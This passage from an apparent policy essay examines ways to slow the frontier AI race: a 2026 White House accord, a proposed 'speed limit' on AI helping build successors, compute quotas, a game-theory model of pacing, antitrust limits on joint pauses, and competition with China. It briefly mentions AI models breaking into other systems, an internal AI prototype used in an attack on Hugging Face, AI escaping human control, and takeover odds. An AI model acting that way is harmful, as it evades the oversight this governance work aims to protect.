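The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets common safety requirements. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should separately check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

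These checks could catch some corner-cutting. For instance, a committee that received every team's reports might have connected OpenAI's July 2026 outage with the message board another team had seen in May. But the accord doesn't specify how strong the controls must be, so a company with modest controls that work as intended could pass its audit. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may eventually close this gap.

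The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Nothing in the accord would make Larch or Rowan take longer than twelve months, and Gan finds that it would not slow the race.

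### Amodei's speed limit

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Lifland quotes most of them at length, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes all five.

| Principle | What the law would require | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Corner-cutting |
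| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block training or release | Corner-cutting |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the same access as employees | Corner-cutting and distrust |
| Speed limit | A wait before a new model can help to build its successors | Speed |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond certain levels of capability until safety and security catch up | Speed |

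Because the law would bind every American company near the frontier, none would have to slow down alone. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

The speed limit is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Companies already use AI for parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data, so a complete ban would stop much ordinary research. Amodei instead suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During the wait, a company could sell the new model or use it for safety research, but could use only older models to help make future models more capable.

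This rule slows developers most when AI is speeding up research most. A 75-day wait takes up about a fifth of the time between models if a company trains one a year, but more than four fifths if it trains one every three months. The rule therefore applies to acceleration that would continue without rivals, so Larch would have to wait too.

Lifland likes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. He projects that if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

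Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He expects the postponed training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

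Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but would wait 60 to 90 days if everyone had to, and the gap is a rough measure of how much rivals affect it. Competition may not explain the whole gap. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and may extend it, and waiting alone does less good because it reduces only Anthropic's share of the danger.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this inexcusable. He calculates that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, waiting 14 days per generation would delay the escape by 84 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. That follows if speed is the main danger. Someone who thinks the leader's character matters more would worry about who overtakes Anthropic while it waits.

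### What should a limit measure?

Amodei's last principle requires a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in return, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss doesn't include what a model learns later, through reinforcement learning, so a developer that reached the limit could keep making its models more capable that way.

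A government could instead limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The 70 percent rule would also stop laboratories from offsetting extra safety work by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model.

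Companies might still label capability research as safety research. Requiring them to publish their safety results and most of the code would discourage this, because a company that mislabeled its research would be funding work its competitors could use. But companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

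AI Futures Project also considers limiting the risk directly, for example by capping each company at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. However, somebody would have to estimate the risk, and companies would press for low estimates. A fixed limit on computing power is easier to check, but most of the extra time it provides comes at fairly low levels of capability, when extra time is less useful.

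### Could rivals slow down without a law?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

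Two firms that are level at the threshold can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. If the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold, two cutoffs determine which of these is stable, in the sense that neither firm would gain by changing its plan:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Only racing is stable below the lower cutoff, only pacing is stable above the upper cutoff, and both are stable in between.

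Suppose α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both pace. The extra 5 points are worth the risk if the hazard is below 5 percent a year. Above 15 percent, a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did, because it would lose only 15 of the 30 points of growth that its own progress adds. Between 5 and 15 percent, each firm does best by copying the other. Both would be better off if they both paced, but neither can make that happen alone.

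Low danger favors racing, but firms can act only on the danger they perceive. If the true danger were 20 percent but both firms believed it was 3 percent, they would race. A promise to slow down together would not help, because each firm would expect to earn more if both raced than if both slowed down. Someone would have to convince them that the danger was higher or impose a limit.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep level with safety then give up less growth:

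| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Safety at half of full speed | Safety at 80 percent of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Only racing is stable | Both are stable |
| 10% | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
| 20% | Only pacing is stable | Only pacing is stable |

This is an extra reason to fund safety research, but it has limits. If the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. The firms in the model also can't affect the safety threshold, so they can't cut corners on safety.

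Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them. In the example above, a firm that secretly raced for a year would gain a lead of half a year's full-speed progress, and would keep it even if its rival then raced too. With a discount rate of 15 percent a year and a hazard of 10 percent, the firms can still pace as long as the delay before a rival sees new capabilities is less than about six years. At a hazard of 6 percent, the delay must be no more than about one year, and at 5.5 percent, six months. If every rate in the example were four times as high, which may suit AI better, these delays would be a quarter as long.

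Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models that a company has not released. Besides catching corner-cutting, they would then give each company a reason to believe that the others had slowed down. They are probably even more valuable than the theoretical model implies, since it treats unreleased AI models as harmless, but the main AI model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

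Evaluators can reassure rivals only if they are independent. Karpf points out that supervisors inside banks have power because the government puts them there, and he expects voluntary evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn much less will be tempted to apply for those jobs, and if AI companies' backers match the salaries, the evaluators may not be independent. Karpf was writing about the voluntary plan of September. The law Amodei proposed in November would meet part of his objection by making evaluators compulsory, but somebody would still have to pay them.

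### Slowing down as a cartel

When racing and pacing are both stable, the obvious way for companies to settle on pacing is to talk to one another. But competitors who agree to produce less usually break the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation either.

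The legal problem would exist even if the companies' motives were pure. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defense. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an association of engineers, who argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lose such cases may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

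A joint pause needs commitments, notification when a model fails a test, ways to check compliance and penalties for cheating. These features would also help to prove an illegal agreement under antitrust law. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks this would achieve little. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead also warns that fear of antitrust law may discourage companies from testing models together or sharing safety information.

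In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least permit them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because slowing down could be profitable whether or not it made anyone safer. Cartel members earn more by restricting competition, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can earn more by pacing because it helps them avoid a disaster. An outsider who saw only that the companies wanted to slow down together could not tell which motive they had.

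A law would largely solve the problem. Companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring, and legislators can decide how strict the limit is. They could also choose a limit that makes it harder for companies to profit from scarcity. Under the 70 percent rule, for example, companies would have to use most of their chips to serve customers, although those customers would wait longer for better models.

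### One project instead of several

The government could also end the rivalry at home by merging the American frontier developers into a single project. In Gan's model, a single developer is much slower than three racing ones and far less likely to cause a catastrophe.

But that developer slows down because it knows how dangerous its work is. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suppose that a firm's progress hurts its rival only by taking the rival's customers. A merged firm would have no rival to take customers from, so full speed would raise its profits by 10 percent a year rather than 30. It would then pace itself whenever it believed the hazard was above 5 percent a year, whereas two separate firms might race at any hazard up to 15 percent. The merger is therefore an improvement, but below 5 percent the merged firm would still go at full speed, just as the separate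 firms do.

A merger would also leave every other reason to hurry in place. The project would still have debts to repay and patients waiting for new medicines, and its AI systems would still make AI research easier. The Manhattan Project did not slow down once the German threat had faded, and a merged AI project might not either. It might even be able to go faster than any of its members can now, because it could pool their chips, staff and unpublished methods.

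A merger would remove some present safeguards. Customers could not switch to a safer American supplier, and a researcher who resigned in protest would have no other frontier developer in the country to join. Inspecting one project would be easier for the government than inspecting several, but if the government also ran the project, it would be inspecting itself. The merged project would still need safety requirements and perhaps a speed limit, so a merger would not replace the other remedies.

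### Who sets the pace?

Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere but doesn't think he should decide how fast the industry moves. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require and was winning the race when Karpf wrote. A speed limit that delays every company equally tends to keep them in the same order. People who think the leader is the most careful developer will see this as an advantage, while others will see it as protection for the company that helped write the rules.

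Governments can abuse a speed limit too. If officials can block any model they judge too dangerous, they can use that power against a company they dislike. This is a concern for Anthropic, since Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters. Amodei wants a clearly defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgments under any procedure because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers this to letting companies judge their own risks. A limit on computing power would be harder to use against one company because it would apply to all of them in the same way.

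### Rivals abroad

American law cannot bind Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would use up three and a half to five months of that lead before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The United States could probably stay ahead despite that loss, but not through the many years of slowdown that he thinks safety requires.

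An American slowdown might shrink the country's lead less than this comparison implies. AI Futures Project argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Export controls on chips would also protect the lead, but they don't make American developers use it to work on safety.

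Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

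Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two countries would struggle to slow down together while either government thought the danger was low or could hide its progress for long. Embedded evaluators would help too, but each government would have to let foreigners, or people the other side trusted, into its most sensitive laboratories.

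AI Futures Project gives an example in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover. Acting alone, the United States might reduce that to around 40 percent by strictly limiting risk while keeping American companies ahead of China. To reduce it much further, the United States would have to give up its lead or persuade China to slow down too.
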